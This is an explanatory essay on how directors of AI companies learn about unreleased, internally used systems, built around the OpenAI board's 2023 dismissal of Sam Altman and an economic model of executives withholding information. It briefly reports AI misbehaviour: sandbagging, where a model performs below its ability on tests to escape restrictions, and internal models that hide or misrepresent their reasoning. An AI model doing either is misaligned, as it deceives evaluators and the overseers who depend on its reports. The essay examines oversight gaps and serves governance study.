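# How boards of AI companies learn about their own unreleased systems, and how far they depend on executives for it

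## What directors do, and how news of an unreleased AI system reaches them

A board of directors has final authority over a company. It leaves daily management to executives, the senior employees under a chief executive, and supervises them. It appoints the chief executive, sets their pay, reviews the company's results, approves its strategy and can dismiss the chief executive, as the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did in November 2023. The typical board of a US public company has eight to eleven members, according to O'Hare's *Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors*, and the chief executive is often the only member the company employs. The others, called outside directors, tend to be executives or retired chief executives of other firms, former officials and professors, and they serve part-time.

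Boards assign some subjects to committees, small groups of directors who each examine one subject more closely. For example, an audit committee supervises the company's financial reports, and OpenAI's board has a committee for safety and security.

The directors of an AI developer oversee its chief executive but do not train models or read code themselves. They compare what the executives promised with what happened, ask questions, and vote for a change if the answers are bad enough. Most of the information they use comes from the executives they are judging. This difficulty is greatest with AI systems that the public has never seen. Such a system might become much more capable, or begin to speed up the company's own research, and it is unclear whether the directors could find out if the executives preferred to keep it from them.

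### AI systems at work inside their developer

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system for its own work, whether or not the public can also use the system. The system might write the company's code, search its data or run its experiments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) use the term more narrowly, for systems available only inside the company that built them. These systems are the hardest for a director to learn about, because nobody outside the company can try them. They may also behave differently from anything on sale. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change code or start training runs.

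There is little public evidence on how long companies keep AI systems internal before release. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that an employee of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, claimed the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. She drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources and gives no measurements, so "far more powerful" is for now the judgement of insiders.

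Internal acceleration is the speed-up in a developer's AI research caused by its own AI systems. It differs from automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and counts the use of AI for any part of this as automation, regardless of how much faster the research gets overall. If a model does in one day the coding and testing that used to take a researcher a five-day week, and such work fills five weeks of a ten-week project, those five weeks shrink to one and the project takes six. The automated work is five times as fast, but the whole project is only about 1.7 times as fast. Chan and colleagues think at least some acceleration is plausible, though they say limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting new tools into real work could dampen it.

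People worry about even a modest speed-up because it can compound, as the better system helps to build the next one. Stix and colleagues make a rough calculation from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that after a year, training to the same performance takes a third of the computation. If an internal system raised that to ninefold a year, the time *t* needed for one year's progress at the old pace would satisfy 9^*t* = 3, which gives *t* = ½, or six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, though in calendar time it is a doubling. Both descriptions are accurate, but a director who hears only one will get a different picture of the company depending on which it is.

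### Why a director can miss it

A product launch produces evidence that executives do not control. Customers complain, journalists write about the product, outside researchers test it and publish scores, and competitors make comparisons. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so regulators and the public learn only what the company chooses to disclose. An outside director is better placed than a regulator in one way, because a director can question the chief executive in person, but the director needs some prior knowledge to know what to ask.

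A launch also has a date and needs someone's approval, which gives the board a natural moment to ask what the tests showed. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems tend to change continuously, without the release cycles that customers impose. There may therefore be no meeting at which the subject has to come up. Directors may not learn of it from the budget either. Stix and colleagues argue that a steep internal speed-up could come almost entirely from software, without the big hardware purchases that have so far alerted outsiders. Directors would normally notice purchases on that scale in the spending plans they approve.

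Gilson and Gordon describe the part-time independent directors who dominate US public boards as dependent on management for information and heavily influenced by stock prices when they judge its performance. Independent directors held about 20 percent of seats on large public company boards in 1950 and about 75 percent in 2005. In *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, Gordon attributes the increase partly to stock prices having become more informative. On his account, stock prices give directors with little inside knowledge another way to judge executives, but those prices cannot reflect an AI system that investors have not heard of.

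Some news of unreleased systems does reach the public. Mills lists several examples: an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with help from an unreleased version of Claude; an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems; and unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A director could have learnt something from each by reading the news. But the companies chose to publicise the mathematics, and the hack had a victim outside the developer who could talk about it. A company could double its research speed without announcing it, and there would be no outside victim to report it.

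### One finding on its way up

Suppose a researcher gives an unreleased model a research task that normally takes a week and gets a sound result the next day. If this is typical of the model, the directors ought to hear about it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes the levels of management that such news would pass through at a mid-sized AI laboratory. Research leads are responsible for the risks of individual projects, and managers of broader research areas may sit above them. An executive such as the chief scientific officer has ultimate responsibility within management and answers to the board.

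The finding can drop off this ladder at four places:

- nobody measures it;
- somebody measures it but does not pass it up;
- it reaches the executives, who leave it out of the board papers;
- the executives misstate it to the board.

Information about a system is most likely to be lost unnoticed when nobody measures what the system can do. On that first day, the researcher has only an anecdote. Turning it into a finding would take something like a randomised trial, in which some staff do a set of tasks with the model and some without. Chan and colleagues rate such trials as far more work than a staff survey or automated tests. The easier methods have known faults. Surveys collect impressions. Automated tests mostly cover software engineering, with little on choosing which idea to pursue, and nobody is sure how their scores translate into real productivity. A researcher with a deadline can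 simply use the model without measuring its effect. Test results may also be misleading because of how the model behaves. Stix and colleagues discuss "sandbagging", in which a system performs below its real ability on a test and so escapes extra restrictions. If that happened, the board would be misinformed even if everyone in the reporting chain was honest.

Suppose the research lead does run a survey, and most of the team report that the model saves them days. It is not obvious that the lead should pass this on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that even a company that tracks the automation of its research, as Anthropic has in published figures, has no agreed value at which the risk counts as excessive. Without a threshold, the lead is free to escalate the result but has no duty to, and may well decide not to burden the next manager up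 with it. Schuett reports a related criticism of layered risk management, that the staff who check on risks may not realise they see only what the people running the work choose to show them. Staff can seldom bypass their managers, either. Junior officers have little or no contact with directors, and O'Hare thinks fear for their jobs makes it very unlikely that they would go over their superiors' heads.

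If the chief scientist does tell the chief executive, the finding still has to get into the board papers, the documents that executives prepare for directors before a meeting. At US public companies, according to O'Hare, the general counsel or company secretary usually compiles these papers, with much help from the chief financial officer. The chief executive then reviews the package and can decide what it includes. It typically runs to 200 or 300 pages, and most large companies send it at least five days ahead. Her figures date from 2015 to 2018 and describe public companies in general, so an AI developer may do better or worse. The papers lean towards financial results and tend to follow the format of the last meeting, which leaves no obvious place for a new kind of fact, such as the speed of research. Directors can ask for one to be added, but O'Hare finds that boards are not very good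 at asking.

A typical large public company holds about eight board meetings a year, and between meetings the chief executive judges whether news can wait for the next one. A board on that schedule would have met about four times during the six months in which OpenAI was using GPT-4 internally.

Even if a written report to the board includes the finding, the wording may mislead. "AI tools have raised the productivity of our research staff" would be true of either a two percent gain or a week's work done in a day. An executive could give only the 1.7 figure for the project to calm the directors, or only the fivefold gain on the task to impress them. The executive could also lie. A vague or slanted statement is still better than an omission, because it raises the topic and lets an alert director ask for the numbers behind it. Directors have little time to ask, though, because a regular meeting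 at about half of large companies lasts three to five hours, and presentations take up a good part of that.

### Why executives might hold back

Competition is the motive for secrecy most particular to AI. Stix and colleagues argue that if the first company to reach a much stronger system stands to take most of the market, each developer gains by hiding its progress. Their argument concerns secrecy from rivals, which in principle doesn't require keeping the board uninformed. But outside directors often run other companies, and each additional reader of a board paper could leak it. Stix and colleagues consider it conceivable that access could be limited to the chief executive and senior executives, excluding the board, or to the chief executive alone, though they do not claim that any company works this way.

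Executives may also fear that a board that learns of a dangerous system might slow it down, and a pause hurts a company more when competitors carry on. O'Hare observes that some chief executives regard the board as an obstacle to their plans and keep information from it to stay in charge. Mills quotes no director on this point, but she reports that researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models fear executives will put profits ahead of safety. The companies answer that they are prepared to go slower. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Several employees complained instead that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. If they have, they cannot report those dangers accurately to the board.

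Executives often have innocent reasons for not telling the board something. A single fast result is weak evidence, since the same model may waste three days on a trivial bug the following week, and directors would soon stop reading reports if an executive sent them every such episode. Directors also make conflicting requests. In surveys that O'Hare cites, 31 percent asked for more concise reporting and 36 percent for more frequent updates. People also put off bad news in the hope that it will improve. And some officers have never been told that informing the board is part of their job; at more than 42 percent of the public companies in one study, senior officers got no advice from the company's lawyers about their legal duties. Because the board papers look the same in all these cases, a director can't easily tell an executive who is waiting for better data from one who is withholding data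 that is already good.

### What depends on who knows

If research speeds up inside one company and few people know, those few can decide how to use the advantage before anyone else can object. Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an executive and a handful of trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next system and come to use it for their own ends, either deliberately or through gradual drift. Corporate abuse has usually required many people and left written records. They think that with AI systems doing the work, it might require far fewer people and could be much harder to detect. The scenario is speculative, but control could become this concentrated without anyone having bad intentions. Chan and colleagues note that if automation leaves radically fewer human researchers, a handful of people under limited checks could end up making the decisions about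 dangerous capabilities. The researchers who leave are also the ones who might have reported such a capability to their superiors, or gone around them.

AI systems leave extensive logs of what they did, and Chan and colleagues think these could make their work easier to audit than the same work done by humans. A board with access to these logs might know more about its company's research than any board has before. But Mills's sources report that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning, so someone who does not answer to the executives would need to read the logs carefully.

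## OpenAI's board and its chief executive, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. The directors were supposed to put the mission of building AI for humanity's benefit ahead of investors' returns. In November 2023, three of the six directors were OpenAI executives: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

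On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, but some came out over the next two and a half years. Toner described several in a podcast interview in May 2024, and the journalist Keach Hagey reported others in a 2025 book that drew on insiders' accounts. In April and May 2026, a trial in Oakland, California, produced sworn testimony from Toner, McCauley, Sutskever, Altman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, had brought the case against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, he accused them of betraying the nonprofit's mission.

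Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Murati and Sutskever have each founded an AI company since leaving OpenAI. But Sutskever kept a financial interest in OpenAI, which he testified had grown since he left, so he had a reason not to damage the company.

### ChatGPT and the unreleased GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified by video that the board learned of the launch from social media rather than from the company's leaders, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, reported that Toner saw screenshots on Twitter. Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she had come to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme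 concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony calls for caution because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but it agrees with Toner's on this point.

Altman said at a conference in May 2024 that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection, and that the company had talked a lot with its board about its release plans. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in *The Economist* that month that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That helps to explain why executives might have thought the launch too minor for the board, but it doesn't contradict Toner's account of how she heard about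 the launch. The model's earlier availability also means that the directors had not missed a jump in what OpenAI's systems could do, since ChatGPT was a new way of using it.

GPT-4 was a bigger advance, and the directors knew about it before the public did. The board was already discussing its features the winter before OpenAI launched it in March 2023. The disputes were over what executives told the directors about its safety reviews. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, was meant to review models before release. It was a group of staff, not a board of directors.

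Hagey reported that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that this body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, gives the same numbers. A journalist's account from insiders is weaker evidence than sworn testimony, but this one is compatible with Toner's 2024 interview, in which she said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If Hagey is right, this is the clearest case of a director catching a false statement by asking a question. Directors generally have a legal right to see company records, but Toner also needed a clear record to exist and enough doubt about the chief executive to ask for it.

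Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before the DSB had approved it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety, testified about this at the trial. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the model reached the public there through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and lists the episode among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. According to Hagey, the directors found out when an employee stopped one of the outside directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the missed review. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

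Not knowing about the Indian test was a serious gap for the directors, who were deciding how much to rely on the DSB when somebody had just gone around it. Altman may not have thought the test important enough to raise, and a limited trial of a model due for release within months was hardly a catastrophe. The directors learned of it because one employee knew about the lapse, happened to meet a director and was willing to speak. Even the DSB's approval gave only rough assurance that a model was safe. According to Lopatto, Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety, and that the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

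### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The next disagreement was about Altman's ownership of a fund that OpenAI set up in 2021 to invest in young AI companies. OpenAI said publicly that it would manage the fund, but Altman legally owned it. Toner said in her 2024 interview that he had presented himself as a director without a financial interest in the company and had not told the board that he owned the fund.

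According to Hagey, a director learned in the summer of 2023 that something was odd by overhearing a dinner-party conversation about where the fund's profits were going. The directors then questioned executives for months before they understood the arrangement. OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he had no financial interest in it. In 2024 the company transferred control to someone else. None of this shows that Altman profited. The months of questioning are more relevant to what a board can find out, because the fund was an ordinary legal entity with documents and an owner, far easier to describe than an AI model's abilities, and the directors still struggled to get a straight account of it from the people who ran the company.

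### What Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo

In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4, which it announced on 6 November. Murati testified that Altman told her the company's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

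The testimony of McCauley and Sutskever shows that the model in this episode was GPT-4 Turbo. Dupré refers only to a new AI model, as does Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, so the episode is easy to confuse with the Indian test of GPT-4 some months earlier. McCauley named GPT-4 Turbo when she described the same false claim about the lawyers. In Sutskever's deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI asked him about a passage in a memo he had written, under a heading about Altman lying to Murati over the DSB, and called it "the Turbo matter".

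Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman misdescribed the lawyers' view, but it does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its safety review. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman had released the model without one, and put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law, as an assumed fact. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, but that it was not his job as an expert witness to establish whether it had happened. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether the model had gone through the DSB, he said he did not know. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review.

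Altman made this statement to Murati and not to the directors, who could find out about it only if an executive told them.

### Sutskever's memo

*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial copy of his sworn testimony of October 2025, describes how Sutskever told the outside directors what Murati had told him. He had been discussing Altman's conduct with D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. At some point D'Angelo, or perhaps all three, asked whether he had screenshots to support what he was telling them. He collected some, wrote a memo around them and sent it only to those three directors. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought the directors should dismiss Altman.

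The lawyer who questioned Sutskever said the memo was 52 pages long, while some press accounts give about 70. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure includes a similar memo criticising Brockman, which Sutskever testified that he also wrote and sent to the board. The length of that second memo is not public, but if it was about 18 pages, both figures would be right.

Sutskever sent the Altman memo as a disappearing email because he worried it might leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Brockman, the chair, did not get it either. Toner gave a related reason for secrecy in her 2024 interview, saying the outside directors expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board once he suspected they might act against him.

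Secrecy made the allegations hard to check. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. For the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he relied on her account of Jason Kwon's view and did not ask Kwon, a senior lawyer at OpenAI. He also wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after talking to Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. The claim had passed through at least three people by the time the outside directors read it. The memo suggested other people the directors could talk to, including the research leaders Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed this up.

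Under questioning he conceded that he had thought he knew whether Altman supported a review of GPT-4 Turbo, but that his knowledge was second-hand. He said such knowledge could be very useful, but was "an invitation for further investigation". The memo could still be right, and Murati later confirmed under oath that Altman had been untruthful about the lawyers, undermined her and set executives against each other. But the directors had not heard that testimony in November 2023, and they had become less dependent on Altman largely by relying on Murati instead.

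Sutskever, who was a director as well as chief scientist, testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He did not try to bring the matter to a board decision earlier because removal did not seem feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. That balance changed when three directors, including Zilis, left during 2023. Sutskever also had little everyday contact with the outside directors. He said he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings.

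The directors could not always trust what they heard about one another. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, which reported on McCauley's testimony, Altman then falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board. Sutskever did think the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and he had at one point supported Toner's removal. In March 2024 Altman apologised publicly for how he had handled a dispute with a former director who he believed was harming OpenAI, saying he should have shown more grace and care.

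### Five days in November

By mid-November the directors had a good deal of information, some of it well supported, but they still lost the dispute over Altman's removal. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), Sutskever and the three outside directors signed the decision to remove Altman on 16 November. They announced it the next day, removed Brockman as chair and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman then resigned. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

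Employees and investors wanted to know what Altman had done, but the board said little more than that his lack of candour hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities. Its reticence is understandable, because colleagues had supplied the evidence in confidence and much of it was unchecked. Some episodes also sound minor on their own. An employee who hears that Altman misquoted a lawyer about a safety review could easily think it a misunderstanding. The directors saw a pattern over time, which was hard to explain briefly.

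The people who had supplied the evidence did not defend the decision in public. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". This does not necessarily contradict the evidence she had supplied, since someone can think a chief executive dishonest and still think the company would not survive losing him suddenly. But her position left the board without the one executive who could have confirmed much of its case.

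Sutskever misjudged the staff, testifying that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. At a meeting with the directors, executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible reading of a nonprofit's duties, because a charity does not exist to preserve the business it owns, but it must have sounded alarming to people whose jobs and savings were in that business. Some of them also feared losing a chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars, according to a 2025 account by the journalist Karen Hao that Slashdot quoted.

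On 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group, and it was ready to hire their colleagues too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The board had the power to dismiss a chief executive by majority vote, but a walkout on that scale would have left it in charge of a company with almost no employees. Sutskever also signed the letter. In Hao's account, his resolve began to weaken once he saw that OpenAI might collapse, and he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider.

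The directors agreed to Altman's return on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined him.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* that the dismissal failed because the directors refused to give reasons and Murati did not support them. He thinks it would have worked if they had been open from the start and better organised. Nobody can test this. The share sale and Microsoft's offer would have given employees reasons to side with Altman whatever the board disclosed, and he could have rebutted a detailed accusation item by item. But the directors asked hundreds of employees to accept a conclusion without evidence, and those employees knew Altman far better than they knew the board. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

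### The WilmerHale review and the replies

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI said in a summary published in March 2024 that the firm had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the earlier board and Altman. The firm concluded that the earlier directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without telling important stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer.

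The finding about safety is compatible with the episodes over the DSB, because the directors' complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them, not that GPT-4 was too dangerous to release. Safety reviews were one of the subjects on which they thought he had misled them. Toner and McCauley responded to the review by saying that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". WilmerHale's summary does not settle whether particular statements by Altman were false. OpenAI never published a full report, and journalists have since reported that the review produced no written findings. If so, even later directors could not look up how the investigators had judged the three GPT-4 enhancements or the claim about the lawyers.

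Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he felt too removed from the process to judge the investigation's integrity.

The later board defended Altman. In their *Economist* article, Taylor and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's claims about OpenAI. They wrote that WilmerHale had dismissed the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and consistently collegial with his management team. In a statement to the podcast that had interviewed Toner, Taylor also said that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. Taylor and Summers's experience is good evidence of how Altman treated them, but weaker evidence about 2022 and 2023, because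 a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal over candour has a strong reason to be forthcoming with the next board. Directors who lack a piece of information also usually do not know that they lack it. The employees' letter showed loyalty to Altman and fear for the company, but few signatories could have known what he had told the directors.

Altman has consistently denied dishonesty. At the trial he would not accept that the board had fired him for lying, and called the episode miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice. He described the dismissal as an "incredible betrayal" that surprised him, and said the directors had given little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reported. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes. Asked whether he had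 misled people in business, he replied that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson and, when pressed, said "I do not think so", according to DW. Some colleagues take his side. Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who expected history to show that Altman was no more flawed than anyone and more virtuous than most.

The trial did not resolve any of this, and no court has decided whether Altman deceived his directors. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) noted that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight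 Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* reported that the case was going to appeal. Even a verdict on the merits might not have helped much, because Musk's complaint concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, and a jury could have decided that without deciding whether Altman had deceived the board.

The testimony is still more useful than what was available in 2023. Toner and Zilis, who have very different loyalties, agree that the board did not hear about ChatGPT from management. Murati and McCauley agree on the false claim about the lawyers. But witnesses also get things wrong, and Toner has publicly disputed Sutskever's account of brief merger talks with Anthropic that weekend. Hagey's account of the three GPT-4 enhancements, the hallway conversation and the dinner party deserves somewhat less confidence than the sworn testimony, although nothing in the testimony contradicts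 it.

### Q* and what the directors knew about research

While the public was still guessing at the board's reasons for the dismissal, Musk agreed with a social media user who suggested that there might be a "bombshell variable" nobody knew about, as Mollman (2023) reported. An unreleased capability seemed to fit that description. On 22 November 2023 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. The discovery involved a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). Given a lot of computing power, the system could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of a primary school pupil. Language models of the time were unreliable on problems with a single right answer, and some researchers took steady success on them as a sign that a system was learning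 to reason.

Reuters had not seen the letter, and the staff said to have written it did not respond to its questions. Reuters described the letter as one item on a longer list of the board's grievances. It also reported that Murati had mentioned the letter to staff, but an OpenAI spokesperson said she had only told them what the media were reporting, without commenting on whether it was accurate. The Verge then reported that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the board had never received such a letter and research progress had played no part in the dismissal.

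The denial is the more convincing account of why the board acted. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati as interim chief executive for two days, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale ruled out the pace of development as a cause, and the allegations that OpenAI's lawyer went through with Sutskever were about lying and management. Somebody may still have written a letter that did not affect the decision or never reached the directors.

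The research was real. Altman called the report an "unfortunate leak" when The Verge asked him about it a week later. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, and press reports identified it as the project's product. The public could therefore use the system about ten months after the first reports of it.

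It is unclear whether the outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, knew about Q* in November 2023. Sutskever, who also sat on the board, did know about it. According to The Information, a technology news site, he had led the underlying work. The outside directors would have needed him or another executive to tell them what the system could do and whether it mattered.

The episodes over launches give little reason to expect that the outside directors would have found out by themselves about a system kept inside the company to speed up its research. Users posted screenshots of ChatGPT, Toner could ask to see an approval for the GPT-4 enhancements, and an employee knew that the Indian test had not gone through a required review. The DSB's job was to review models before release, so a system used only internally might never have come before it, leaving Toner no approval to request. An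 employee could still have approached a director, but only to say that the work seemed to be going faster. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's research was accelerating in this way in 2023, or that Altman hid such a thing from the board. If it had been, the outside directors' best source would have been Sutskever, who had waited at least a year for the right moment to act on his doubts about Altman.

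## What economists have found about executives' control of board information

By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's outside directors were checking what Sam Altman told them and had come to believe that he told them too little. In one economic theory, strict monitoring itself gives executives a reason to withhold information. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005), a working paper that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2007, describes a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors her, which here means blocking her plans and imposing its own when it disagrees. The board does both jobs better when it knows more about the company, so an executive who shares information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to overrule her.

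### Why a strict board may hear less

The model covers a single, unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The company can carry out only one of a very large number of projects. The chief executive always knows which group of projects is worth examining. The directors have time to examine only one group, so their expertise is useless unless they pick the right one. With probability *c*, only she knows which group that is, and she decides whether to tell them. Otherwise, they identify it without her help.

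The directors then try to take control of the decision. If they succeed, they choose the project that looks best for shareholders. If they fail, the executive chooses, and the directors can only advise her. Her favourite project differs from the shareholders' by an amount *g*. She also values control itself, because if the board overrules her, her staff may respect her less and other employers may find her less attractive. The directors know that she will bend their advice towards her own preference, so they tell her only a range in which the best project lies. This is still more useful to her than no advice.

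How hard the directors fight for control depends on their independence, *I*, which runs from 0 to 1. Opposing the executive costs little for someone with a career elsewhere and a lot for an employee whose career depends on her. Let *V* be the executive's uncertainty about the best project when she gets no useful advice, and *v* the smaller uncertainty that remains after good advice. (Both are variances, meaning the average squared distance between her best guess and the truth.) Adams and Ferreira show that the board takes control with probability *I*(*v* + *g*²) if it knows the right group of projects, and with probability *Ig*² if it does not. By telling the directors, the executive raises the chance that they will overrule her by the difference:

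*p* = *Iv*

If *b* is the value she puts on control, she shares the information when

*V* − *v* ≥ *p*(*b* − *v*)

The left-hand side is her gain from better advice. The right-hand side is the added risk of losing control multiplied by the harm to her if she loses it. That harm is slightly less than *b*, because an informed board that overrules her will choose well, and she cares about the result too.

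Because *p* rises with *I*, there can be a level of independence above which the executive tells the board nothing. Shareholders might then prefer a "friendly" board, whose directors are less independent of her, because a tougher board can't monitor her well without information. Adams and Ferreira don't consider independence harmful in itself, but they argue that it isn't enough to improve governance unless boards also get better access to information.

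For illustration, suppose a chief executive values the directors' advice at 3 and her control of a decision at 5. If telling the board about the decision raises her chance of losing control by *p*, her expected loss is 5*p*, so she tells them if *p* is at most 0.6. Now suppose the decision concerns frontier AI research, about which the outside directors can teach her very little, so she values their advice at only 0.5. The limit falls to 0.1. If *p* is 0.2, she would tell the board about the ordinary decision but not about the research, even though the directors are equally strict in both cases.

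The variable *p* is the amount by which sharing information raises the board's chance of intervening, not its overall chance of intervening. If the directors would intervene half the time whatever they knew, the executive would lose nothing by telling them. She has most to fear from directors who would leave her alone unless they learned something specific, such as that an unreleased system has dangerous abilities.

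### How far the model fits an AI developer

The model only applies if directors know something useful that the executive does not. A former finance chief or diplomat may well have good advice for an AI company about a share offering or a dispute with a government, but few outside directors could improve on a chief scientist's choice of experiments. An executive might therefore share information about the business freely but withhold it about the research. Directors who found her frank on the subjects they understood would have little reason to suspect that she was withholding anything.

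A second assumption, that the executive always has the information and gets it without effort or expense, is doubtful for internal acceleration, which a company may never have measured. In principle a board could threaten to penalise an executive who withholds information. Adams and Ferreira set that possibility aside because part-time directors may not know what to ask for, and because a penalty makes little sense if there is a good chance that the executive has nothing to report. Silence about internal acceleration is harder to punish because an executive who has never commissioned a measurement of research speed can truthfully say that she has no figures.

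The executive in the model can disclose information to the board or withhold it, but she cannot lie. The OpenAI directors believed they were dealing with false statements as well as omissions, and the model does not address how a board would detect false statements. It also leaves out all other employees, which may make the board's position look worse than it is, because OpenAI's outside directors got much of their evidence from other executives.

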